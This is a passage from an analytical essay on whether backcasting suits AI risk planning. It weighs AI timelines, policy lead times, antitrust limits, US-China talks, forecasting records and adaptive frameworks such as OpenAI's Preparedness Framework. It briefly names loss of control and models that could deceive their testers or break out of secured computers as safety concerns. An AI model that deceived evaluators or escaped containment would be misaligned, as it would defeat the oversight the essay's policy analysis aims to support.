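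Private insurers could cope with losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, according to Trout and colleagues, but would struggle with much larger ones. They suggest a scheme like the one for American nuclear power, in which ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the rest. The two private layers would cover about 0.014% of a $100 trillion loss. Governments could pay for more, but only by passing the cost to taxpayers, many of whom would also be victims, and no insurance could cover human extinction.

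### Unpriced benefits

AI also has benefits that its developers are not paid for. The head of the British cyber agency says AI lets people find and fix security flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Everyone who uses Linux gains from that, including people who have never paid an AI company. But the agency's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

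Nobody knows whether the unpriced benefits of AI are larger than its unpriced harms, and the answer may differ from one use to another. The answer matters a great deal for whether society should want more AI or less, but less for how careful developers should be. Suppose the model with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of harm also brings other people $300 billion in benefits. Releasing it would be better than never releasing it. But the $10 billion of extra testing is still worth $50 billion to the world and only $0.5 billion to the company, as long as it doesn't delay the benefits too much.

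### When an externality favours backcasting

An externality alone is not a reason to backcast. The power company AEP Ohio announced that household electricity bills would rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Ohio's regulator now requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Critics say the rule has flaws, but the regulator could design it from forecasts of demand and cost, without first describing a desirable long-term future for Ohio.

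Taxes can work in the same way. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists proposals to tax data centres' electricity, computation, or the "tokens" of text that AI companies sell. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found that the people most exposed to AI's dangers are often not the ones responsible for preventing them. It notes that the same is true of aircraft and medicines, where standards and liability help reduce the mismatch.

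The right tax for a catastrophe is hard to set because nobody knows the expected harm. If the chance of a $100 trillion disaster is 0.01 percent, the tax should be about $10 billion. If it is 1 percent, the tax should be about $1 trillion, the company's entire value. For most harms, a regulator can start with a rough estimate, see what happens and adjust the tax. This works if mistakes are small enough to repair or compensate for.

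An externality is a stronger reason to use backcasting if the harm is severe and irreversible, or too large for anyone to compensate. Regulators can't learn the right tax from a catastrophe that ends civilisation, and victims can't collect damages from a bankrupt company. It then makes more sense to decide in advance what must not happen and work out which measures have to be in place first. The economist Martin Weitzman similarly argued in 1974 that a fixed limit tends to work better than a tax when nobody knows what it will cost to reduce a harm and the damage rises steeply past a certain level.

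*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner acting for everyone would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even an almost negligible long-run risk of extinction, particularly if the planner cares about the distant future and expects AI to bring fast growth. The result depends on those assumptions, and it concerns how much to spend rather than how to plan.

Irreversibility can also support adaptive planning, since people who might make a permanent mistake have good reason to keep their options open. And a fixed limit doesn't always require a backcast. Regulators can set a maximum risk for nuclear reactors and let engineers find ways to meet it. Working back from the limit becomes more useful when staying within it would require structural change, which is what goal analysis tests. The expert survey offers some evidence that limiting AI risk might require such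 change. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 5 percent for each of the 24 risks they considered, even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective measures. These estimates are opinions, and the measures the experts had in mind may not be the best available.

Loss of control fits this stricter condition best because its worst outcomes would be permanent. The worst harmful uses, such as an engineered pandemic, would also do permanent harm, but most of the attacks of autumn 2026 would not. Companies can't undo the leak of an address, but they can compensate the victims and improve their security. Governments can compensate people who lose their jobs, but a group that used AI to take power might be very hard to remove.

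### Complexity

Dreborg's condition of complexity holds more fully for some kinds of AI risk than for others.

| Problem | Sectors where remedies would have to work | Levels of government |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI companies, chip makers, data centres | National regulators and international agreements |
| Harmful use | AI companies, cloud services, software makers, and any organisation with data or systems to protect | Police, national cyber agencies, data protection regulators and cooperation across borders |
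| Livelihoods and power | Employers, schools, welfare and tax systems, media | Local and national governments, with international agreements on taxing mobile companies |

Loss of control could affect everyone, but the risk may come from only a few companies. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business use, according to Trout and colleagues. A regulator would have far fewer people to persuade than the Dutch transport planners, who had to change how millions of people travelled. This advantage would shrink if open models caught up or if countries refused to cooperate.

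Complexity is a reason to use backcasting when fixing a problem in one place moves it elsewhere. If one AI company blocks hackers, they can switch to an open model or an illegal reseller. If insurers stop covering losses from AI, their customers bear them. If one country taxes computing, companies can build their data centres in another. Planners who start from a future with few successful attacks have to consider all the routes an attacker could take, whereas a forecaster who studies one company's filters may miss most of them.

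But complexity also makes a backcast harder to check. In the systems that the management scholar Dave Snowden calls complex, people can see what caused what only afterwards, so a detailed path to a distant goal may be little more than a guess. The Swedish energy researchers could check their plans by calculation, but nobody has a comparable model of how employers, schools and tax systems would respond if AI did most office work.

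## Whether there is enough time, and anyone able to choose

Dreborg's last condition is a time horizon long enough to allow deliberate choice, which also requires somebody able to choose. The low-lying island state had decades to act but almost no influence over the sea. For AI, both the time and the ability to choose are in doubt, because some well-informed people expect the most important developments within two years and it is unclear who could change their course.

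### When people expect advanced AI

Backcasters usually look decades ahead, and even the studies that Kishita and colleagues call short-term cover 10 to 20 years.

Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought that superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, was probably most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. He expected AI that matches the best human AI researchers sooner, within a couple of years and perhaps within months.

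Patel's main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics, where AI could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024 but was settling famous open questions two years later. Patel thinks AI research suits these systems even better, because mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, while AI companies mostly want to know whether a change improves a model. A system that can try many ideas is therefore very useful to them.

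Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discuss whether better AI could keep accelerating AI research with a fixed supply of computing power and little new data. Erdil thinks the evidence that it could is weak. He puts the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent.

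Kokotajlo's group relies heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate to conclude that AI will probably overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027. Tadepalli replies in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that METR studied only the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields to excel in them, and that data could take a long time to collect.

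Surveys give later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. It asked them when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports an older survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues.

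| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than the best human AI researchers | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Superforecasters on the panel | April to May 2026 | AI better than most professionals at non-physical work | 2047 (median, if before 2100) |
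| Experts on the panel | April to May 2026 | The same | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 (median) |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 (median) |

The dates are far apart partly because they refer to different events. Full automation of labour requires businesses to adopt the machines as well as inventors to build them. But the AI researchers expected it to come 69 years after machines could beat people at every task. That is a very long time for adoption, so the wording of the questions probably also affected their answers.

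The panel's dates also look earlier than they are. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the event would happen before 2100, and then a date on the assumption that it did. An even chance overall therefore requires a conditional chance of

0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

The experts' medians reach 50 percent in 2050 and 75 percent in 2065, which puts 62.5 percent at about 2057. This date is approximate because it treats the medians as one person's view.

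AI has recently progressed faster than forecasters expected, which is a reason to expect earlier dates than the panel's. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. In the spring survey, the panel's experts expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours. This shows the panel was too cautious about software over a few months, but it is weaker evidence about every office job over several decades.

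Each of the three problems in AI risk also has its own deadline. For loss of control, it may be when AI companies hand most of their research to AI, which is the earliest event in the table. Harm to livelihoods depends more on how quickly employers adopt AI, so the later dates are more relevant. Attackers were already using AI widely in the autumn of 2026, so the deadline for harmful use does not depend on a future event.

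### Time measured in lead times

One way to judge a horizon is to count how many times the necessary measures would fit into it. Geurs and van Wee allow 15 to 30 years for renewing the vehicle stock, so the Swedish energy planners, with 45 years, had time for between 1.5 and 3 renewals. If the first generation of cleaner vehicles disappointed them, they would probably have a chance to correct it.

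The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that schedule, the duties will take effect 6.6 years after the proposal for some systems and 7.3 years after it for others. Both periods are within the range that Geurs and van Wee allowed for Dutch transport regulations.

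Patel's couple of years before AI matches the best AI researchers would contain

2 / 6.6 = 0.3

of such a process. Erdil's 14 years until 2040 would contain

14 / 6.6 = 2.1

or 1.9 with the longer figure. By this measure, Erdil's forecast leaves about as much room as the Swedish planners had, even though 14 years is short by the usual standards of backcasting. Patel's forecast does not leave time for even one new law of this kind.

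Some measures are much faster. The amendment that postponed the duties also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and the ban took effect about a year later (*AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026). Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September, and the company adopted its 14-day wait within about two months.

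| Measure | Lead time | How many fit into 2 years | How many fit into 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law like the AI Act | 6.6 to 7.3 years | 0.3 | About 2 |
| Amendment to an existing law | About 1 year | 2 | 14 |
| A company's own rule | About 2 months | 12 | 84 |

The fast measures in the table are also small. Hardly anyone defends nudification apps, and a 14-day wait barely burdens Anthropic. A binding limit on training would meet far more resistance, even as an amendment to an existing law. This is a problem for backcasting, which is supposed to help with structural change. If only marginal changes fit into the time available, a planner could choose among them with ordinary methods.

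Lead times can shrink in an emergency, as they did when the war cut off Sweden's oil. Rules could also take effect faster in AI than in transport. A rule for new cars affects only a small part of the traffic in its first year, but people replace AI models so quickly that a rule for new models could soon cover most use. It would not cover open models that people have already downloaded.

Other delays make the position worse. If making AI safe depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet, the lead time is unknown. Outsiders such as regulators may also start late, and if they learn of an advanced system six months after its developers do, they have six months less to act. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them expected companies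 or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use.

The pace could also change in the middle of a plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters. If that happened, planners who had counted on six years would have only two.

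Planners can act without deciding which forecaster is right. If a legislature started work now on a law that took as long as the AI Act, its main duties would apply from mid-2033 or early 2034. Erdil expects full automation to take until 2040, but still gives a 20 percent chance of AI that outdoes every human expert before 2029. Even on Erdil's forecast, the law has at least one chance in five of coming too late. This is a good reason to begin with measures that work within a year or two. Slower measures are still worth pursuing because they would probably arrive in time.

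### Effects that outlast the decision

One reply to these calculations is that planners should consider how long the effects of AI will last instead of how soon it will arrive. If decisions made before 2030 determine how people live for centuries, AI has a longer planning horizon than any railway.

The reply is right about the stakes, but lasting effects don't give anyone more time to decide. If a government has one month to choose the site of a dam that will stand for 200 years, the dam's long life is a reason to choose carefully, but it doesn't extend the deadline.

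People have more time to choose if they can change the effects later, as they can with much of the harm to livelihoods. If AI makes a few companies enormously rich by 2030, a parliament can tax them in 2035, provided it still has the power. But with a permanent loss of control, people would have to make all their choices beforehand.

Many effects are in between. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) applies the Collingridge dilemma to AI. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time they understand the harms, it is widely used and hard to change. One expert surveyed for the paper worried that if governments wait for wide adoption, the market may settle into an unsafe state that is even harder to correct. Change would still be possible then, but it would get harder every year.

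When a quick decision will have lasting effects, there is reason to think about a distant goal first, which is one part of backcasting. The American constitutional convention of 1787 took less than four months to draft rules that have lasted more than two centuries. The delegates knew broadly what kind of government they wanted but could not foresee what it would face, so they included a procedure for amendments. People could similarly describe a good world in 2050 before deciding what to do about AI by 2028. But the delegates could submit their draft to the states for approval, while a group that describes a good future for AI may have nobody to submit it to.

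### Who would make the change

Josefin Wangel argued in *Exploring social structures and agency in backcasting studies for sustainable development* (2011) that backcasting studies concentrate on what should change and pay much less attention to who would change it.

The Dutch transport study has this weakness, although it is unusually specific about policies and dates. Geurs and van Wee assume that much of politics and society outside transport will already have changed when their measures begin. They also say that the Dutch would probably have to make policy in a radically different way to act in time, but they don't say who would bring that about. Quist's version of backcasting deals with the problem more directly because, according to Kishita and colleagues, it analyzes what has to happen, how, and who would do it.

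For AI, describing a desired future is easier than identifying who could bring it about. Planners can describe a 2035 in which the world developed AI slowly and tested every system thoroughly. But when they work back from it, they soon have to name whoever slowed development down and explain why nobody else carried on at the faster pace.

A developer that stops can delay a dangerous system only until the next developer that keeps going reaches the same point. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading company is American, three months ahead of its closest American rival and nine months ahead of its closest foreign one. If it stops alone, the system arrives three months later, or nine months later if the American government stops all American companies. A longer delay requires an agreement between countries.

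On these numbers, a single company could gain enough time to change its own rules, and the American government could gain almost enough to amend an existing law. Only a group of states could gain enough for something like the AI Act. The calculation assumes followers keep to their own pace. They might slow down, because they learn a lot from the leader, or speed up as they win the leader's customers and staff.

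### What companies can do together

American antitrust law makes it risky for the few companies that lead AI development to agree to slow down. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported a slower pace.

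The subscribers would have to show that the companies had an agreement, and competitors can say similar things in public without one. But the suit may discourage companies from jointly promising to delay new models, which would look much more like what the law forbids. A cartel hurts customers by holding back products to raise prices, and a court might find it hard to tell that apart from a joint delay for safety, which would also hold back products.

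Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing test results, but it would probably not protect an agreement to stop training.

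A law that required every company to wait would remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The government is therefore better suited to act than the companies are together, at least for delays.

### What one government can do

The United States government is the only one with direct authority over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It could require the companies to wait, put inspectors in them and restrict exports of the chips that their foreign rivals need. A backcast for the American government would therefore have an actor with considerable power, though that actor might not be willing to use it.

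A short timeline also limits who can act. If AI overtakes the best AI researchers by the end of 2028, it will happen under the present American president, and no later election will affect the decision. Planners working towards 2050, by contrast, can hope that voters will change their minds. Ojanen and colleagues also argue that AI companies now set the timetable more than parliaments and elections do.

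The European Union, by contrast, has a comprehensive AI law, but none of the leading companies is European, so its control is mostly limited to what they sell in Europe rather than what they train elsewhere. Other countries sometimes copy its rules, but European experts were divided about whether they would do so for AI.

Those experts took part in a Policy Delphi, a kind of Delphi survey designed to find disagreements about policy instead of a consensus. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people in 2024, and 29 answered at least one of the two rounds. In the first round, 22 experts rated how likely and how desirable various developments were. The table gives the share who chose one of the two highest ratings.

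| Development | Desirable | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade | 86 percent | 28 percent |
| Severe restrictions on larger and more capable models within a few years | 48 percent | 9 percent |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up within ten years | 0 percent | 81 percent |

Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the measures experts wanted most were among those they thought least feasible. The gap between what the experts wanted and what they thought feasible is large, but not every unlikely measure was popular. They thought restrictions on large models even less likely than global governance, and fewer than half of them wanted such restrictions. Only two of the 22 experts worked in industry, and a panel with more company staff might have answered differently.

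A measure rated unlikely may still be possible. Each government might want a treaty but call it unlikely because it expects the others to refuse, even though they could all agree to one if they trusted one another. Backcasting was designed for goals that look improbable from the present, and it could help identify what each government would need to see before it agreed. But the experts also thought that competition between the great powers was making cooperation harder, and describing a better future doesn't remove that obstacle.

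In the second round, the experts considered money and staff for enforcement the most important way to keep the AI Act effective as technology changes, ahead of the technology-neutral wording that European lawmakers have long favoured. The European Union has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which had not yet taken effect. A backcast over several decades needs an actor that keeps working towards the same goal, and the Union changed course within two years of passing the law.

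### What the United States and China can do

The United States and China could together gain much more time than either could alone. In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human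 control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement included this agreement.

The talks make it somewhat more plausible that the two governments could act together, but neither has yet committed to delaying anything. An incident channel would be useful in a crisis. To slow development, the governments would also need a limit they both accept and a way to check each other's compliance.

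Governments have occasionally done this quickly. Diplomats began negotiating the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in December 1986, and it took effect in January 1989. If diplomats negotiated an AI treaty as quickly, it could take effect around the time Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers. But the Montreal negotiators had an easier task, because the chemicals came from a small number of manufacturers that could develop substitutes, and no country expected the chemicals to give it military superiority.

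Most other countries can influence AI only through alliances, trade or supplies that the leading companies need. A small country with none of these would do better to follow KTH's advice for actors without influence and prepare for several futures. The Netherlands has more influence because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could usefully work back from an international agreement to find out when restrictions on those machines would help and which countries would have to join.

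## Whether fast and unpredictable change favors forward methods

Even a government with real influence over AI may doubt that it should plan by backcasting. AI has changed so much in two years that a plan reaching decades ahead can look pointless. The argument has four steps:

1. AI changes fast.
2. People can't foresee the changes well.
3. A path worked back from a distant goal therefore goes out of date before anyone has followed much of it.
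4. Planners should instead work forward from the present and adjust as they learn.

Few people who follow AI would now dispute the first premise. The second is a claim about forecasters, who have left a record.

### The record of AI forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute has scored the first 38 of the 172 questions. The table gives the probability each group assigned to four AI results that came true.

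| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |

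All four results depended on how well language models reason, so this looks more like one large mistake than four separate ones. The forecasters also weren't cautious about technology in general. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Their combined forecasts were much more accurate, but still no better than the rule. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so a planner can't pick the right long-range forecaster by best recent score.

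Forecasts for a single year have done better. Around the end of 2024, the online publication AI Digest surveyed 421 people, most with some experience in AI, about where AI would stand a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened.

| Measure | At the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
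| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2 percent | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

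The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because an OpenAI model reached 24 percent while the survey was open. The forecasters still predicted most of the test results well. Their revenue forecast was much less accurate, and revenue depends on what people do with AI as well as on its capabilities.

Longer forecasts about mathematics went badly wrong. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd, who expected faster progress than most people, had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

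### From 5 to 97.6 percent in 14 months

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. That autumn, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48, or 13 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In May 2026, traders on a play-money prediction market, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, thought the best score by the end of the year would most likely be between 60 and 80 percent. They put the chance of a score of 90 percent or more at 4 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

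A different way of extending the trend would have come closer. Todd points out that on such tests a rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. A forecaster who followed the ratio of solved to unsolved problems would have seen it grow from 5/95 to 13/87, or 2.8 times, in about three months. Eleven more months at that rate give

(13/87) × 2.84^(11/3) = 6.9

solved problems for each unsolved one, which is a score of 87 percent. Adding the same number of percentage points each month gives only 42 percent. The better method was still fragile, because so few problems lay behind the early scores. If the first score had been 6 percent instead of 5, the projection would have dropped to 77 percent.

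Errors in the test also caused some of the surprise. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026, so scores from before and after the correction are not strictly comparable. A model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. But even if every faulty problem had been impossible to pass, and Tier 4 had the same share of them, a perfect model would have scored 58 percent in 2025, while the best actual model scored 5 percent.

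The nearly perfect Tier 4 score did not show how well the same model would do on problems that nobody had solved. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems 68 open problems posed or collected by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent and the others solved none. Larger efforts were settling famous problems in the same period, so the low score reflects the $300 budget and is not an upper limit on what AI can do. A planner who had correctly predicted the Tier 4 score would still not have known which open problems AI would solve, or when.

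### Smooth totals and surprising parts

Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities has risen fairly steadily, but it averages abilities that develop unevenly. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an early estimate of 166 for the model's overall score, slightly below the figure Epoch published later. The model scored 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, a gap of about five months of progress at the usual rate of 14 points a year. Someone who predicted the overall score exactly could therefore have been wrong by months about either ability.

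Something similar happened to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the things they could measure was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario described, and they later raised this to about 75 percent. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts the pace at 70 to 90 percent. That is a good result for such a specific scenario, even allowing for the forecasters grading themselves. Individual predictions varied more in accuracy. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, its market value reached $500 billion months later than predicted, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent instead of the predicted 85.

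The second premise is therefore true of particular abilities and of what people will do with them several years ahead, but much less true of the overall pace of change over a year or two. The particulars matter most for safety. A regulator who wants to prevent loss of control needs to know when models will be able to deceive their testers or break out of a secured computer, and can't learn that from a point on a general index.

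AI may improve forecasting. Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody yet knows how well these systems handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. Planners mostly need answers to conditional questions, because they want to know what would happen if they took a particular action.

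### Which methods unpredictability hurts

If people can't predict AI, they should rely less on forecasts, but that is no reason to rely less on the other forward methods. People developed exploratory scenarios and adaptive planning because they expected forecasts to fail, so an unpredictable technology is close to the ideal case for these two methods.

When forecasts are unreliable, backcasting becomes more attractive because a backcaster doesn't need to know which future is likely. But exploratory scenarios and adaptive planning benefit at least as much. A backcaster still has to know what is possible, which has also been hard to judge in AI. The Swedish energy researchers could handle their uncertainty about bioenergy by using a high value and a low one, but it would have been much harder to plan around an energy source that nobody had thought of.

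So a supporter of backcasting can't cite the forecasters' mistakes against someone who uses scenarios, and a critic who thinks AI is too unpredictable for backcasting can't then recommend forecasting. The relevant comparison is between backcasting and the other two forward methods.

### Scenarios for AI

In *Scenario Planning for AI X-Risk* (2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Corin Katzke argues that neither experts nor forecasters predict AI reliably, so planners should use scenarios to test each strategy in several plausible futures. X-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of extinction or of permanently losing a good future.

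They begin by choosing the features of the world that matter most and giving each a few possible values. Katzke's simplest examples use one feature, and a slightly more complicated one combines two. The first is whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people, will arrive in about 5 years, in about 20, or not within the period. The second is whether making it safe will be easy, moderately hard or nearly impossible. Together they give nine scenarios. A compulsory delay between models might achieve a lot if AGI is 5 years away and safety is moderately hard, but very little if safety is easy.

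Planners have to look at the features in combination. Most people worried about AI would rather it arrived in 20 years than in 5, but if safety proves easy, an early arrival could be better because the benefits come sooner. However, the number of combinations grows quickly. According to Katzke, the features in Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law allow 486 scenarios, so the researchers considered most features separately and missed how they interact. Kilian and colleagues used 14 features with 47 values in total, which can combine in 15,116,544 ways. They reduced these to four scenarios by asking experts which values were likely.

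That last step requires forecasts. A planner also needs them whenever a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, which Katzke thinks is the usual case. The planner then has to judge which group of scenarios is more likely. Katzke accepts this need for forecasts and presents scenarios as a complement to them, partly because scenarios show which questions are worth forecasting.

Katzke also recommends that planners describe "theories of victory", or ways the world could avoid an existential catastrophe. These may be more useful than descriptions of disaster, because it is easier to design a strategy for reaching one outcome than for avoiding many. Robinson gives nearly the same reason for backcasting, although Katzke is arguing for a forward method.

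### How adaptive planning works

Adaptive planners write a strategy they expect to change, and decide beforehand when and how to change it, rather than trying to write one that suits every future. Walker, Rahman and Cave described such a procedure in *Adaptive policies, policy analysis, and policy-making* (2001). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, revised in April 2025 and still in use in 2026, follows much the same pattern.

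1. Make first moves that are useful in most futures. OpenAI builds tests for dangerous abilities and ordinary protections against misuse, which it would want however fast AI developed.

2. Choose signposts, the things to watch. In 2023 OpenAI chose four: cybersecurity, persuasion, the ability of models to act on their own, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

3. Set triggers, the levels at which a signpost calls for action. OpenAI used four levels: low, medium, high and critical. A model reached the high level for weapons if it gave people with basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat, or enabled an expert to develop a new kind.

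4. Prepare the responses. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI has to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the high level.

The procedure has had at least one clear success. Forecasters in AI Digest's survey gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its weapons risk rating to high during 2025, and OpenAI did so. It had already written down what to do in that case, so it didn't need a correct forecast.

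The triggers have been hard to measure, though. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having reached the high level for biological weapons. It called this a precaution and said it lacked definitive evidence. Testers have to use substitutes because nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would be to help beginners make a weapon.

OpenAI has also changed its signposts. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with it through its other policies. The forecasters had thought it 40 percent likely that a model would reach the high level for persuasion that year, but OpenAI removed the category before anyone could settle the question. In the same revision, it allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly.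 A company in a race has an obvious reason to want this clause, but it lets the least careful competitor influence OpenAI's response.

Companies can miss a trigger as well. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. Developers normally measure their own models, and if they find that a trigger has been crossed, they have to accept a delay or an expense.

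Companies are partly to blame when triggers are missing or moved. Adaptive planning would work better if an outside body set and measured the triggers, but it has another difficulty that no outside body could remove.

### Triggers need time

A trigger has to go off early enough for the response to take effect. The planners of London's flood defences can manage this, because the sea rises by millimetres a year and gauges record it. For AI, suppose that some danger begins at a particular score on Epoch's index, that the index keeps rising by 14 points a year, and that a response takes L years to work. The trigger must then be at least

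14 × L

points below the dangerous score. The lead times here are those of Anthropic's 14-day rule, the European ban on "nudification" apps and the AI Act.

| Response | Lead time | Distance of the trigger below the danger |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own rule | 2 months | 2.3 points |
| Amendment to an existing law | 1 year | 14 points |
| New law like the AI Act | 6.6 years | 92 points |

The index doesn't measure danger, but it can illustrate two ways a trigger could fail. First, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record by 5 points in one release, and a jump of that size could take models from just below the trigger for a company rule to well past the point of danger. Second, the trigger for a new law would have to go off more than six years before that point, when models were still so weak that hardly anyone would take the danger seriously.

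Fast change therefore favours adaptive planning only where the responses are also fast. Slow measures have to start before the warning sign appears, so planners cannot wait for it. To choose these measures, they have to reason backward, even if only for one or two of them. They have to ask what people would need to have in place when the danger arrived and how long each part would take to prepare.

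### Small steps and correctable ones

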